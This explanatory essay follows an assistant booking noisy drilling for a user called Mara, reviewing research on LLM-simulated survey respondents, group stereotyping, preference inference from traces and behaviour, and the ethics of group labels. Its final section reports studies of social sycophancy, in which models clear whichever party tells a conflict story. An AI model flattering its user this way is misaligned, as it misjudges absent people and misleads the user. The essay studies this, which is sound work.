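Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of questions. Models are trained on text about decades of polls on well-known topics and can probably reproduce the results, but drilling at 7 a.m. is not one of those topics. If a model estimates 20%, the real figure could easily be 30%, which would change the booking. Others besides *Aplaud* want to save on fieldwork, but *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that synthetic answers "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions". That warning probably wasn't meant for drilling appointments, and for a small inconvenience a rough figure may be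 better than none.

Simulated people agree with each other too much. In the test by Suchecki and Florès, answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash varied 87% as much as the real ones, and those from GPT-5-mini only 62% as much. Running GPT-5-mini again on the same profile restored little of the missing variation, because the variation between runs was only about 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles left unexplained. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that on one question, 71.5% of people chose to synthesise information instead of summarising it, compared with 99.8% of their simulated counterparts.

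This matters for Mara's building because most of the expected loss comes from a minority. If one person in five minds badly, that group accounts for 4 of the 4.8 points of expected loss. A simulation in which nearly everyone gives the typical answer, that a little drilling is fine, could miss that group and put the weighted loss near 5 instead of 24. It would still lead to the right booking here, 7 a.m., but it would also lead to 7 a.m. in a building where 40% of the neighbours mind badly, and there that would be the wrong booking.

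Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated people, each from one real person's profile, and compared each one's answers with the real person's on 15 questions about topics such as trust, immigration and climate change. The correlation between the simulated and real answers was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

Chen and colleagues compared language models with a lookup table, built from real data, that returns the most common answer among people with the same background. Many earlier tests lack this comparison. On the American questions, the table predicted 58.9% of individuals correctly, and no language model did better. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, got 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table got about 39% right and the language models between 17% and 28%. Using larger models did not solve the problem. *Validating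 LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using richer profiles, where models trained directly on the survey answers predicted individuals better than all four language models it tested.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether answers simulated by 37 language models could replace real ones as data. The researchers fitted a regression to each model's simulated respondents and used it to predict real people's results. For 20 of the 37 models, the predictions were worse than guessing the average for everybody.

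Results are somewhat better for *digital twins*, simulations that draw on a person's own earlier answers, but they vary a lot. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports a correlation of 0.46 on one questionnaire, while Suchecki and Florès cite a set of 19 studies in which it averaged about 0.2. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), the twin answered only when it was at least 75% confident and otherwise left the question to the person. It answered about half of the questions and was off by 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. Mara's assistant can't pass the remaining questions to a neighbour who has never heard of it.

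### How much a person's background explains

The poor results for individuals are only partly due to the models. The share of *variance explained*, or R², measures how well one thing predicts another. Here it is 0 if a person's background predicts their answer no better than the overall average does, and 1 if it determines the answer completely. In the European data, the 31 facts in each profile explained 19% of the variance in real people's answers. Using those facts perfectly would give a correlation of √0.19, or about 0.44, with individuals' answers. The language models' correlation was roughly three fifths of that.

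Existing models that are more capable than the ones tested may close some of the gap between 0.28 and 0.44. A more flexible method than the researchers' regression might also get slightly more predictive information from the same 31 facts. But most of the variation is between people with the same profile, so a better model can't predict it from the profile.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, had already made this point with a wider range of questions. They used regressions on ten datasets to test how well what was known about raters predicted their ratings of texts, for instance for how toxic, polite or ironic the texts were. Background explained less than 10% of the variance in nine of the datasets and 10.6% in the other. In their comparison case, the 2012 US presidential election, background and political attitudes explained 72% of the variance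 in votes.

They then gave language models the same facts in a prompt. The best could capture about 81% of what a regression could when the facts were informative, and none beat the regression. When the facts explained less than 10%, the prompts often helped not at all. The models were GPT-4, Llama 2 and others of that period, so those scores are history. The figures for people don't depend on the model, and newer data agree with them. Chen and colleagues found that Americans' political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. (The models in their test behaved as if politics mattered far more, which is a form of caricature.)

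Whether 10% is a lot depends on the decision. Suppose some characteristic divides the population into two equal halves and explains 10% of the variance in who minds early drilling badly. If 20% mind overall, about 7% would mind in one half and 33% in the other. The characteristic would be a poor guide to any one person, since even in the more sensitive half about two people in three don't mind badly. But if all ten flats held people from that half, the weighted loss would be about 36 and the assistant should book 11 a.m. If the characteristic explained only 1.5%, about 15% would mind in one half and 25% in the other, and 7 a.m. would be right whichever half the residents came from. The four groups in the invented survey explain about 3%.

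A characteristic that only weakly predicts preferences can therefore matter when most of a building's residents share it, because the booking depends on a total and individual errors partly cancel. It is much less useful for decisions about one person, such as when researchers try to predict what an unconscious patient would choose.

### The wrong place, date or question

The housing agency's survey was almost ideal because it asked about the noise and the hour in question. An assistant will more often find a figure from somewhere else.

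MRP can adjust for differences between places only in the characteristics its table includes. It adjusts for Mara's district having more night workers than the country as a whole, but not for thin walls unless the survey recorded how people's buildings were made. Older surveys cause a similar problem. Before working from home became common, people had to get up earlier, so more of them would have been awake at 7 a.m.

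People who answer polls may also differ from those who don't. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans respond to a pollster's calls and texts. A night worker asleep in the afternoon is probably less likely to pick up, and is one of the people whose views matter most here.

A survey question can mislead even when its wording looks right, because people may mean different things by the same words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read descriptions of how an AI should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant that the AI should cite sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted it to voice unpopular views. Similarly, one respondent who reports being "bothered by noise" may be thinking of music every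 night, while another may be thinking of a single morning's drilling.

Answers to even a well-worded question don't determine how many points to assign to each person's annoyance. The assistant assumed that people who "mind badly" lose 20 points each. If they lose more than 26, a 20% share of such people is enough to move the booking to 11 a.m. A survey that asked how much people would pay, or what they would give up, to avoid the drilling would be more useful than one that asked only whether they minded.

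When a survey may not match the people affected, an assistant can count it as fewer people than it contains. Suppose the assistant learns that a contractor drilled at 7 a.m. in the building next door last month and that three of the five residents minded a lot. If it counts all 400 survey respondents, 80 of whom mind, the estimate becomes 83 out of 405, or 20.5%, and it keeps the early slot. If it counts them as 20 people, four of whom mind, the estimate becomes seven out of 25, or 28%, and it books 11 a.m. The developer can choose how much to reduce the count by checking how well surveys from some towns predicted the answers in others. A survey that predicts other towns poorly should count for less when the assistant uses it in Mara's town.

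## When group data turns into stereotyping

An assistant that learns that a neighbour works nights could raise its estimate of the chance that he would mind the drill badly from the district's 22.6% to the night workers' 30%. *Stereotyping* here means treating a person as having the preferences attributed to a group, ignoring both how much its members differ and any evidence about the person. The 30% estimate doesn't meet that definition because it leaves a 70% chance that he hardly minds, but a note in Mara's contacts calling him "noise-sensitive" would meet it.

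People object to stereotyping for different reasons. One person says the description of her group is false. Another accepts the description but says it doesn't fit her. A third would object even to a correct prediction, because she doesn't want others to judge her by her group. Better data would satisfy only the first person.

### Wrong descriptions of a group

Survey figures can be poorly measured or out of date. Language models add another source of error. They learn from text whose writers rarely mention their own race, age or disability. When a text does mention "a blind person", the writer is often sighted. A model prompted to answer as a blind person may therefore reproduce what sighted people imagine a blind person thinks.

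*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models' portrayals of 16 identities with answers from 3,200 participants. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers prompted four models from 2023 to answer as members of each group and compared the results using six measures of similarity per model. On a question about what life is like for the group in America, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 23 of 24 comparisons for a White person, perhaps because White Americans seldom mention their own race and other people do. One of GPT-4's answers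 about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, expressed regret about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

The effect depended on the question. When the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, the models' answers were no closer to the imitations than to the real answers. But in almost every case, the models' answers varied less than people's did. A hundred answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the model's randomness setting produced gibberish before the answers became as varied as people's.

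Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured how much GPT-4 exaggerates a group's identity when it writes as a member of that group. They had it write forum comments as 15 kinds of person on 30 pairs of topics, each pair with a general and a specific version. They also collected comments by an unspecified "person" on each topic, and comments by each kind of person on no particular topic. They used the words that distinguished these two sets to build a scale from the topic to the group. A comment about computers that scores near the group end is mostly about the writer's identity, and GPT-4's comments as a non-binary person often were. The non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest.

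General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so an assistant that has to consult a model would do better to ask about an hour of drilling at 7 a.m. than about older people and noise. The scale also misses some stereotypes. The comments GPT-4 wrote as a woman scored low for caricature, although one written without a set topic was about her delight in a new vacuum cleaner.

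More recent models have the same fault. Chen and colleagues compared the share of variation that a person's group explains in real answers and in simulated ones:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}.$$

Americans' political views accounted for 10% of the variation in their real answers about gender roles and 1.5% in those about confidence in banks. In the simulated answers, these shares were 60% to 69% for gender roles and up to 67% for banks. A simulation can flatten groups and caricature them at once. If everyone in a group gives nearly the same answer, the variation within groups shrinks and the share explained by group membership rises, even when the gap between groups is the right size.

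The simulations in these tests also exaggerated the gaps between groups. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested, the typical gap on the American questions was 2.3 times the real one. The simulation picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, exaggerated less, so there is no reason to expect today's larger models to be free of the problem.

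An error of that size could change the time of Mara's booking. Suppose 25% of people over 50 mind early drilling badly, compared with 15% of younger adults, and all ten of her neighbours are over 50. The weighted loss is 28.75 points, so 7 a.m. is still right. If the model exaggerates the ten-point gap by a factor of 2.3, its estimate for the over-50s rises to 31.5% and the weighted loss to about 35, and the assistant would book 11 a.m. instead.

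Not every test finds caricature. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight mostly open-weight models 1,144 invented people to play, each with 26 characteristics, and had them rate 131 ethical scenarios. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. This is hard to reconcile with the figures for gender roles, unless each characteristic has less influence when the list is long. The same project did find exaggeration on a personality questionnaire. The models that followed their assigned traits most closely put people with "high" and "low" traits more than six standard deviations apart, and psychologists already consider a difference of two huge. In written self-introductions, the models mentioned gender 89% of the time, age 30% and social class 23%, although age and class probably have more to do with who is asleep at 7 a.m.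 than gender does.

The models are better at predicting the direction of group differences. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents correctly predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four characteristics tested. That would help a housing agency decide whom to survey, but it wouldn't give an assistant a numerical estimate to apply to a particular neighbour.

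### Accurate figures that reveal little about one person

Now assume the survey is good and the two rates are exactly right. The groups are equal in size, so 20% of everybody minds badly, and a neighbour of unknown age has an expected loss of 4.8 points. If the assistant learns that he is over 50, this rises to

$$0.25 \times 20 + 0.75 \times 1 = 5.75.$$

If the assistant learns that he is younger, its estimate falls to 3.85. Knowing the group moves the estimate by about one point either way, while two actual neighbours can differ by 19 points.

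The label is also a poor guide to who minds more. If we pick one person from each group, about two times in three they are the same type, either both minding badly or both hardly minding. In 21% of pairs only the older person minds badly, and in 11% only the younger one does. Three in eight of all the people who mind badly are in the younger group, which an assistant might call easy-going.

The label changes nothing for Mara. Even with ten neighbours over 50, the weighted loss stays below 30, so the assistant could have known before looking that the answer would be 7 a.m.

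If an assistant looks up ten strangers' ages for a booking where age matters little, it then holds a list that can outlast the booking. Somebody may reuse that list for a purpose where age matters more or where using it would be unfair. Religion and health would be worse to have on file, and data-protection law treats them as especially sensitive. This is the most practical objection to group labels because it doesn't depend on any theory of what stereotyping is.

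### Accurate predictions that may still wrong someone

In 1965 the managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told employees not to serve a rowdy crowd of young queer customers, and the employees turned away anyone who looked queer. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, points out that the protesters' leaflet did not dispute the generalisation about queer customers. Even if they had been rowdier on average, a customer who had sat quietly would still have had grounds to complain.

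Philosophers disagree about what it means to treat a person as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that it means taking into account all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, apply this to an admissions officer who rejects an application because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the officer is at fault for ignoring the applicant's CV, which he had in his hand.

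On this account, Mara's assistant can use the district's figure and still treat the neighbours as individuals, because it has no CV for anybody in the building. But the more an assistant could easily find out about a stranger, the more it seems obliged to look, and most people would not feel more respected for having been researched. "Reasonably" therefore has to exclude information that would be intrusive to collect.

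Benjamin Eidelson objects that the evidential account turns a particular way of wronging somebody into a general duty to be careful with evidence. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he argues that the requirement is to respect a person's standing as an individual, which he explains in terms of autonomy, and that this doesn't forbid generalising from groups. The admissions officer goes wrong by assuming that the applicant's group settles what the applicant will do, when that is up to the applicant.

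Munch and Knudsen raise two objections to this account. Wrongly locking someone up disregards her autonomy but not obviously her individuality, so the two can't be the same thing. Treating a person like a piece of furniture also ignores her autonomy, so the account doesn't explain what is special about treating her as *merely a member of a group*. They propose instead that we take due notice of people's agency, including the agency people exercise together. If the residents of Mara's building had voted for quiet before 9 a.m., an assistant that estimated ten separate preferences and ignored the vote would fail to do this.

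It is unclear how much this applies to using a drill that might wake a neighbour. Eidelson's account fits predictions about what someone will choose to do, and waking up is not a choice. A neighbour can reasonably resent a prediction that he will steal or tip badly in a way that he can't resent a prediction that he sleeps in the mornings. The objection is stronger when the assistant predicts a decision, for example when it assumes that an older neighbour would refuse to swap parking spaces and so never asks him.

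Beeghly also gives an example of stereotyping that isn't wrong. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a shop goes up to someone in a uniform, expecting help. She has judged a stranger entirely by apparent group membership, but nobody would say she did wrong, since she harmed no one and showed no prejudice or disrespect. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals can't fully explain why stereotyping is wrong when it is wrong. An assistant that guesses the neighbours would like to sleep is closer to the child's case than to the Dewey's case.

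#### Whether the stakes change what one may believe

Defenders of *moral encroachment* think the belief can be at fault as well as the action. They argue that how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on the moral stakes of being wrong. In a standard example, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his Washington club in 1995 when a woman mistook him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Perhaps nearly every other Black man in the club that night was on the staff. Rima Basu argues that a belief like the woman's can wrong the person it is about. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger worries about *accepting* the generalisation, which means reasoning as if it were settled, because the same people repeatedly bear the harm of mistakes. Sarah Moss argues that we should often keep in mind that a particular person may be an exception.

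Critics reply that morality affects what we should do but not what the evidence supports. If 25% of a group minds noise, 25% is the right estimate, even if it is unwelcome.

An assistant can avoid part of this dispute, because it never has to decide whether a neighbour minds. It can hold the 25%, multiply it by 20 points and move on, and the other 75% stays in the calculation throughout. That comes close to what Moss asks for. The trouble starts when software turns the number into a category. A contact field with the options "sensitive" and "not sensitive" forces the assistant to accept one or the other, and at 25% or 15% either entry will be wrong about a good many people. (Even the correct entries would rest on nothing that the person in question had done.)

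#### Predicting a choice from other people's choices

The autonomy objection has been discussed most fully in medicine, where some doctors and ethicists want to use *patient preference predictors*, statistical models that use the choices of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, discusses an 88-year-old Black man with advanced cancer who can't communicate and has no family. His doctor has read that Black patients more often want more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether to conclude that this man would want a feeding tube.

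Critics object that being Black and 88 is not a person's reason for wanting a feeding tube. His own reasons, such as faith, fear or a brother's death, play no part in a prediction based on his demographic profile. Defenders of the predictors answer that a correlation can be evidence of what a patient would choose without explaining why. A patient's birthplace, for example, might help predict what he wants without being his reason for wanting it. They add that most patients care more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about how the doctors worked it out. Sharadin cites a survey in which 78.9% of patients wanted aggregate data to play a part in decisions about them.

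That answer is fairly convincing for an unconscious patient with no relatives, since nobody else can supply his reasons. It is less convincing for Mara's neighbours, who could be asked. If Mara agrees to put a note through their doors, a prediction is a poor substitute for their replies. If she doesn't, the assistant is guessing because asking is inconvenient. That is a weaker justification than the patient's inability to answer, though the stakes are also far lower than in a decision about a feeding tube.

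Sharadin accepts that predictors may sometimes be justified and asks which facts should go into them. Suppose victims of domestic abuse want palliative care less often because they have come to believe that their suffering matters less. Predictions based on this correlation would rest on a false belief about their worth. In a milder example from housing, tenants who are afraid of their landlord may say in a survey that noise doesn't bother them. An assistant that treats this as permission would schedule drilling near the people least able to object.

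He also thinks that a life-or-death prediction shouldn't use facts remote from a person's identity, such as preferring basketball to American football, even if they correlate with the answer. Reasonable people will disagree about which facts to include and how much each should count, so different models will give different answers. Sharadin suggests giving the reasonable models equal weight. If one model put a neighbour at 25% and another at 15%, the simplest version would average them to 20%, which in Mara's case is the figure the assistant had before anyone mentioned the neighbour's age.

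### What happens without group data

An assistant that uses no group data still needs a prior, which would come from the population average or from its language model's defaults. Both mostly reflect the majority.

Suppose the contractor can come only on Saturday morning or the following Monday, with the same points at stake as before. Nationally, 2% of people would be very bothered by Saturday drilling. Around Mara's building, where many families keep the Sabbath, 40% would. The weighted loss from Saturday drilling is about 7 points using the national figure, so the assistant would book Saturday, but 43 using the local figure, so it would book Monday. An assistant that ignored religion in order to be neutral would disturb observant families week after week.

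Language models have a similar default. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that models lean towards Western, white and masculine perspectives when the prompt doesn't specify a person. They also note that the personas least caricatured in their test tend to be those closest to this default. Leaving a minority group out of the prompt would then replace a caricature of its members with an accurate picture of people outside the group.

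*Differences That Make a Difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking and computer profiling as only its latest form. That seems right, but it shows only that nobody can avoid generalising, and it doesn't help us choose between generalisations.

In the Saturday example, the assistant used a figure for the area and never had to guess which of the ten families was observant. This suggests a compromise that works for many errands. The weighted loss depends only on the total, so a local rate can replace ten individual labels, and the assistant records nothing about any particular family. The compromise fails when the decision singles people out, such as choosing which neighbour's wall to drill through.

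### Checks before using a group label

The simplest check is whether the label could change the decision. The assistant can run the calculation twice, once assuming every neighbour is in the most sensitive group and once assuming every neighbour is in the least sensitive one. If the decision is the same both times, it has no reason to find out which group each neighbour belongs to. In Mara's case, the weighted loss ranges from 19.25 to 28.75 points, below her gain of 30, so the booking stays at 7 a.m. If her gain were 26, the label could change the decision, but only if at least eight of the ten neighbours were over 50.

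When the label does matter, the next thing to look at is who bears the errors. Suppose the contractor must drill through one of two walls, with an older neighbour behind one and a younger neighbour behind the other. The expected loss is lower on the younger side, so the assistant chooses that wall. Now suppose assistants make the same choice in 1,000 buildings:

| Rule | Older people badly disturbed | Younger people badly disturbed | Total |
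|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a wall at random | 125 | 75 | 200 |
| Always pick the younger neighbour's wall | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Using the label spares 50 people overall but doubles the number of younger people who suffer, to 150. They mind the noise as much as any of the older neighbours would have, and they are exposed to it because most people their age don't mind it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes and on whether the same group bears the burden each time. One morning's drilling is probably tolerable, but a rule that sent every noisy job in a city to the same streets would not be, even if each booking looked right by itself.

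*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that language models predict less accurately for older people, historically disadvantaged groups and others who are poorly represented on the internet. An assistant that gets its group data from a language model should trust that data least for these groups.

The last check is whether evidence about the person overrides the group label. The notice asking for quiet mornings raised a neighbour's probability of minding badly from 10% to 80%. Evidence of the same strength would raise an older neighbour from 25% to about 92% and a younger one from 15% to about 86%. Both would then be very likely to mind badly, and their age would make little difference.

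A language model reading the notice may not follow this arithmetic. It might take the older neighbour's notice as a serious request and the younger one's as a joke. A developer can test for this by giving the assistant the same notice twice, changing only the writer's age, and comparing the two estimates. The survey justifies a difference of a few points. If the younger neighbour's request barely moves the estimate, the assistant is stereotyping him, even if its figures for his age group are accurate.

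## Learning from traces, passing behaviour and other people's accounts

Mara photographs her hallway to show the contractor which door is hers. The picture also shows the door opposite, where somebody has taped up a note asking for quiet in the mornings. Her assistant sends the photo on, and it now has evidence about one particular neighbour who has never told it anything. (Whether it should keep what it learns from Mara's files is a question of privacy.)

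How far the note should raise the estimate depends on how much likelier it is to come from somebody who minds badly. Suppose 18% of people who mind morning drilling badly would put up such a note, and 0.5% of people who hardly mind. The note is then 36 times likelier from someone who minds badly. Statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it. The housing agency's survey put the neighbour at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, so the new odds are

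$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 36 = 9$$

to 1, or a 90% chance. That flat's expected loss rises from 4.8 points to 18.1, while the other nine stay at 4.8. The weighted total is

$$0.5 \times (18.1 + 9 \times 4.8) = 30.65,$$

which is just over the 30 points Mara would gain, so the booking returns to 11 a.m. An equally strong notice didn't change the booking when the assistant started from 10% for every flat. It does here because the survey had already brought the total to 24.

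The ratio of 36 is invented, and a real assistant would have to guess it. With any ratio above about 20, the assistant would choose 11 a.m. With a ratio of 10, the neighbour's chance of minding badly would be 71% and the total 28.9, so the assistant would keep 7 a.m. A wrong guess would matter little, since the assistant estimates that the two slots differ by about a point.

Doors without notes are evidence too. If the photo showed all ten doors and the other nine were bare, the chance that each of those nine neighbours minds badly would fall from 20% to about 17%, because 82% of people who mind badly leave their doors bare, compared with 99.5% of people who hardly mind. The total would drop to 28.2, and the assistant would book 7 a.m. after all. An assistant that takes account of notes but ignores bare doors will overestimate how much people mind.

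### Preferences left in the surroundings

People leave most traces without meaning to tell anybody anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot could still learn from them. When a robot starts work in a home, the residents have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, they must have been walking around it, so they probably care about it.

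Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, asks which preferences would have produced the room as the robot finds it. The robot has not seen what happened there, so it considers every history that could have ended in the present state. For each candidate set of preferences, it works out how probable each of those histories would be and adds the probabilities up:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

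Here *s*₀ is the state the robot finds, and *τ* is one possible history of situations and actions. *θ* is a set of preferences, written as a weight on each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The method searches for the weights that make the present state most probable, while also taking into account a prior over the weights. It assumes that people choose almost at random between options they like about equally and nearly always take an option they like much better.

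Suppose there are two equally short routes across the room and one goes through the vase. Somebody who didn't care about the vase would take each route half the time, so the vase would survive ten crossings about once in a thousand cases. Somebody who cared would nearly always leave it standing. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that the person cares about it, even though the robot watched none of the crossings.

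Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where a simulated person, Alice, had been acting before the robot arrived. In one room the robot had to reach a purple door, and its instructions didn't mention a vase on the way. A robot that followed only its instructions walked through the vase, while one that simulated the past went around it. The second robot also assigned a slight positive value to carpets because Alice's likely routes crossed them.

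Another room had a toy train running on a track. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train unbroken and didn't care where on the track it was. For comparison, the researchers also ran a robot that avoided changing anything. It broke the train immediately, because that was the only way to keep the train in the same place. (Such side-effect penalties are a way of choosing actions without estimating preferences.)

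The method could also infer tasks nobody had assigned. In a room with apple trees and two apples in a basket, a robot with no instructions inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and went to pick more. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and a train was running, so the robot delivered the other battery before the train stopped. It also concluded that Alice disliked having batteries in the room, since that explained the missing battery about as well as her wanting the train to run.

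Then the researchers moved the vase far from Alice's route but directly onto the robot's, and the robot broke it. Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was not evidence of her preferences. The failure went away when the robot no longer assumed it knew where Alice had started. She might have started at the purple door, and her shortest path from there would have gone through the vase, so its survival was evidence again. The robot did better with less information about the past because it considered more histories in which Alice could have broken something.

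If the robot assumes Alice has been acting for much longer than she has, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much she wanted what she was working towards. For example, if she picked only two apples in what the robot assumes were a hundred steps, it infers that she can't have wanted them much.

Mara's building has the same problem as the distant vase. Suppose a log in the lobby lists four drilling jobs in the past year, all after 9 a.m. Suppose also that residents book a slot before 9 half the time when no neighbours mind, and a fifth of the time when many do. Four late jobs in a row are then about six and a half times as likely in a building where many people mind. But if local contractors don't start before 9, the log would look the same in either kind of building, and the assistant should ignore it.

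The building's present state is also the work of many people with different wishes, rather than one Alice, and some of them had more say than others. The log records the choices of residents who needed drilling done, so at best it is evidence of what they thought their neighbours would put up with. Shah and colleagues mention several people with different goals only as a direction for future work. They also gave the robot a complete description of how its world worked, which no assistant has. In 2021 David Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced that description with learned models and applied the method to simulated robots with more realistic bodies. These methods still infer the preferences of the person who arranged the scene, and a bystander may have had no part in arranging it.

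Agents may pick up such information without a special method. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) presents evidence that a program trained by trial and error learns something about simulated people's preferences as a by-product when it trains among them, but not when it trains alone.

### Watching what someone does

A self-driving car must estimate what other drivers want within seconds and can't ask them. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Wilko Schwarting and colleagues borrowed a measure from social psychology, *social value orientation*, which expresses how selfish or cooperative a person is as an angle *φ*. The driver tries to maximise

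$$\cos\varphi \times (\text{own reward}) + \sin\varphi \times (\text{the other driver's reward}).$$

An angle, *φ*, can describe how a driver weighs his own interests against another driver's. At 0° he cares only about himself, and at 45° he cares equally about both. Suppose a driver loses 2 points by slowing down to let another car merge, and the other driver gains 3. He prefers to yield if 3 sin *φ* is more than 2 cos *φ*, which is true above about 34°. His angle is therefore probably above 34° if he yields and below it if he closes the gap. A self-driving car can narrow this estimate by observing several such moments, then predict what he will do at the next one. Schwarting and colleagues reported that including the angle reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%.

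Later work keeps the same idea. *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) picks the angle whose predicted path best fits the path the human driver took, and updates it as the driver moves. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates how each driver trades off safety, efficiency and comfort, and derives the angle from that. It treats every vehicle as an "optimal planner", meaning the driver always does what best serves their goals.

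An office assistant could use the same reasoning about a colleague who accepts afternoon meetings but declines every 9 a.m. meeting. She is a better case than Mara's neighbours because the assistant sees her choices in its ordinary work, whereas it would have to watch a neighbour to see comparable ones.

#### Preferences or mistakes

A driver who closes the gap in front of a merging car may be selfish, or he may not have seen the car. A method that assumes drivers always do what serves their goals will infer selfishness in both cases. Estimating the driver's competence as well as his goals could correct this, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both.

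"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is what the person wants, and *p*, the *planner*, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and any behaviour can be explained by any set of wants if the planner is chosen to fit. Suppose a neighbour opens his window at seven every morning. He may want it open and act accordingly. He might also want nothing and open it out of pure habit, or hate having it open and reliably do the opposite of what he wants. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching him can't show which is right.

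Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. A sensible account of a person has to describe both his wants and the particular ways he falls short of them. An absurd account, such as "he wants exactly whatever he does", needs little more than a record of the behaviour, so it is at least as short. Every sensible account also has a mirror image with the wants reversed and the planner reversed to match, and the mirror image is about as short as the original. (The length of a program depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the result fails. Their argument is about reasonable languages.)

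They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that don't come from the observations. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them, for instance that a man who spills coffee on his shirt didn't mean to. A developer has to build them into a system. According to *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), for example, Tian and colleagues estimate how rational each driver is and whether he is leading or following, and update both estimates after each observation. They can do this because they decide in advance what form a driver's goals can take.

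The theorem is less worrying for an assistant than it sounds, since nobody proposes starting with no assumptions about people. It matters most where ordinary assumptions disagree. A neighbour who has never complained about early noise may not mind it, or may mind it and hate confrontation. An assistant can ask its user which is true, but for a bystander it should usually give weight to both explanations, which makes the silence only weak evidence that the neighbour doesn't mind.

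### What the user says about them

Much of what an assistant learns about a bystander comes from its user. Mara might type, "The man upstairs complains about every little noise, so ignore him." Her message contains a report, that he complains about noise, and a judgement, that his complaints don't count. The report is evidence that he minds noise. If people who mind it badly are ten times as likely to complain as people who don't, the report raises the probability that he minds it badly from 20% to 71%. An assistant that adopted Mara's judgement would instead lower its estimate because he complains.

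*TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, has a category for requests that affect a specific other person when the assistant has only the user's account. One example is a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour.

Researchers have mostly studied this with a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave such posts to eight language models. When readers had blamed the poster, the models cleared the poster 42% of the time. An overlapping team, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), found a rate of 51% across 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

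Those figures could partly reflect lenient models or harsh Reddit users. A better test is to describe the same conflict to a model twice, once from each side, and count how often it finds the teller blameless both times. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 conflicts in spring 2026, using both the companies' consumer apps and their APIs, which developers use to build products on the models.

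| Model | Cleared both sides, consumer app | Cleared both sides, API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

The models could only answer that the teller was or wasn't at fault, so some of these may be disputes in which neither person behaved badly. Even so, when a model clears whichever person tells the story, its judgment of the absent person depends on who is telling it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that a model instructed to be sycophantic cleared both sides in 998 of 1,591 conflicts, or 63%. DeepSeek's model exceeded that rate through the API with no such instruction. Klem and Peters couldn't determine why the apps and APIs differ, but a developer who tests a bare model can't assume that the finished product will treat absent people the same way.

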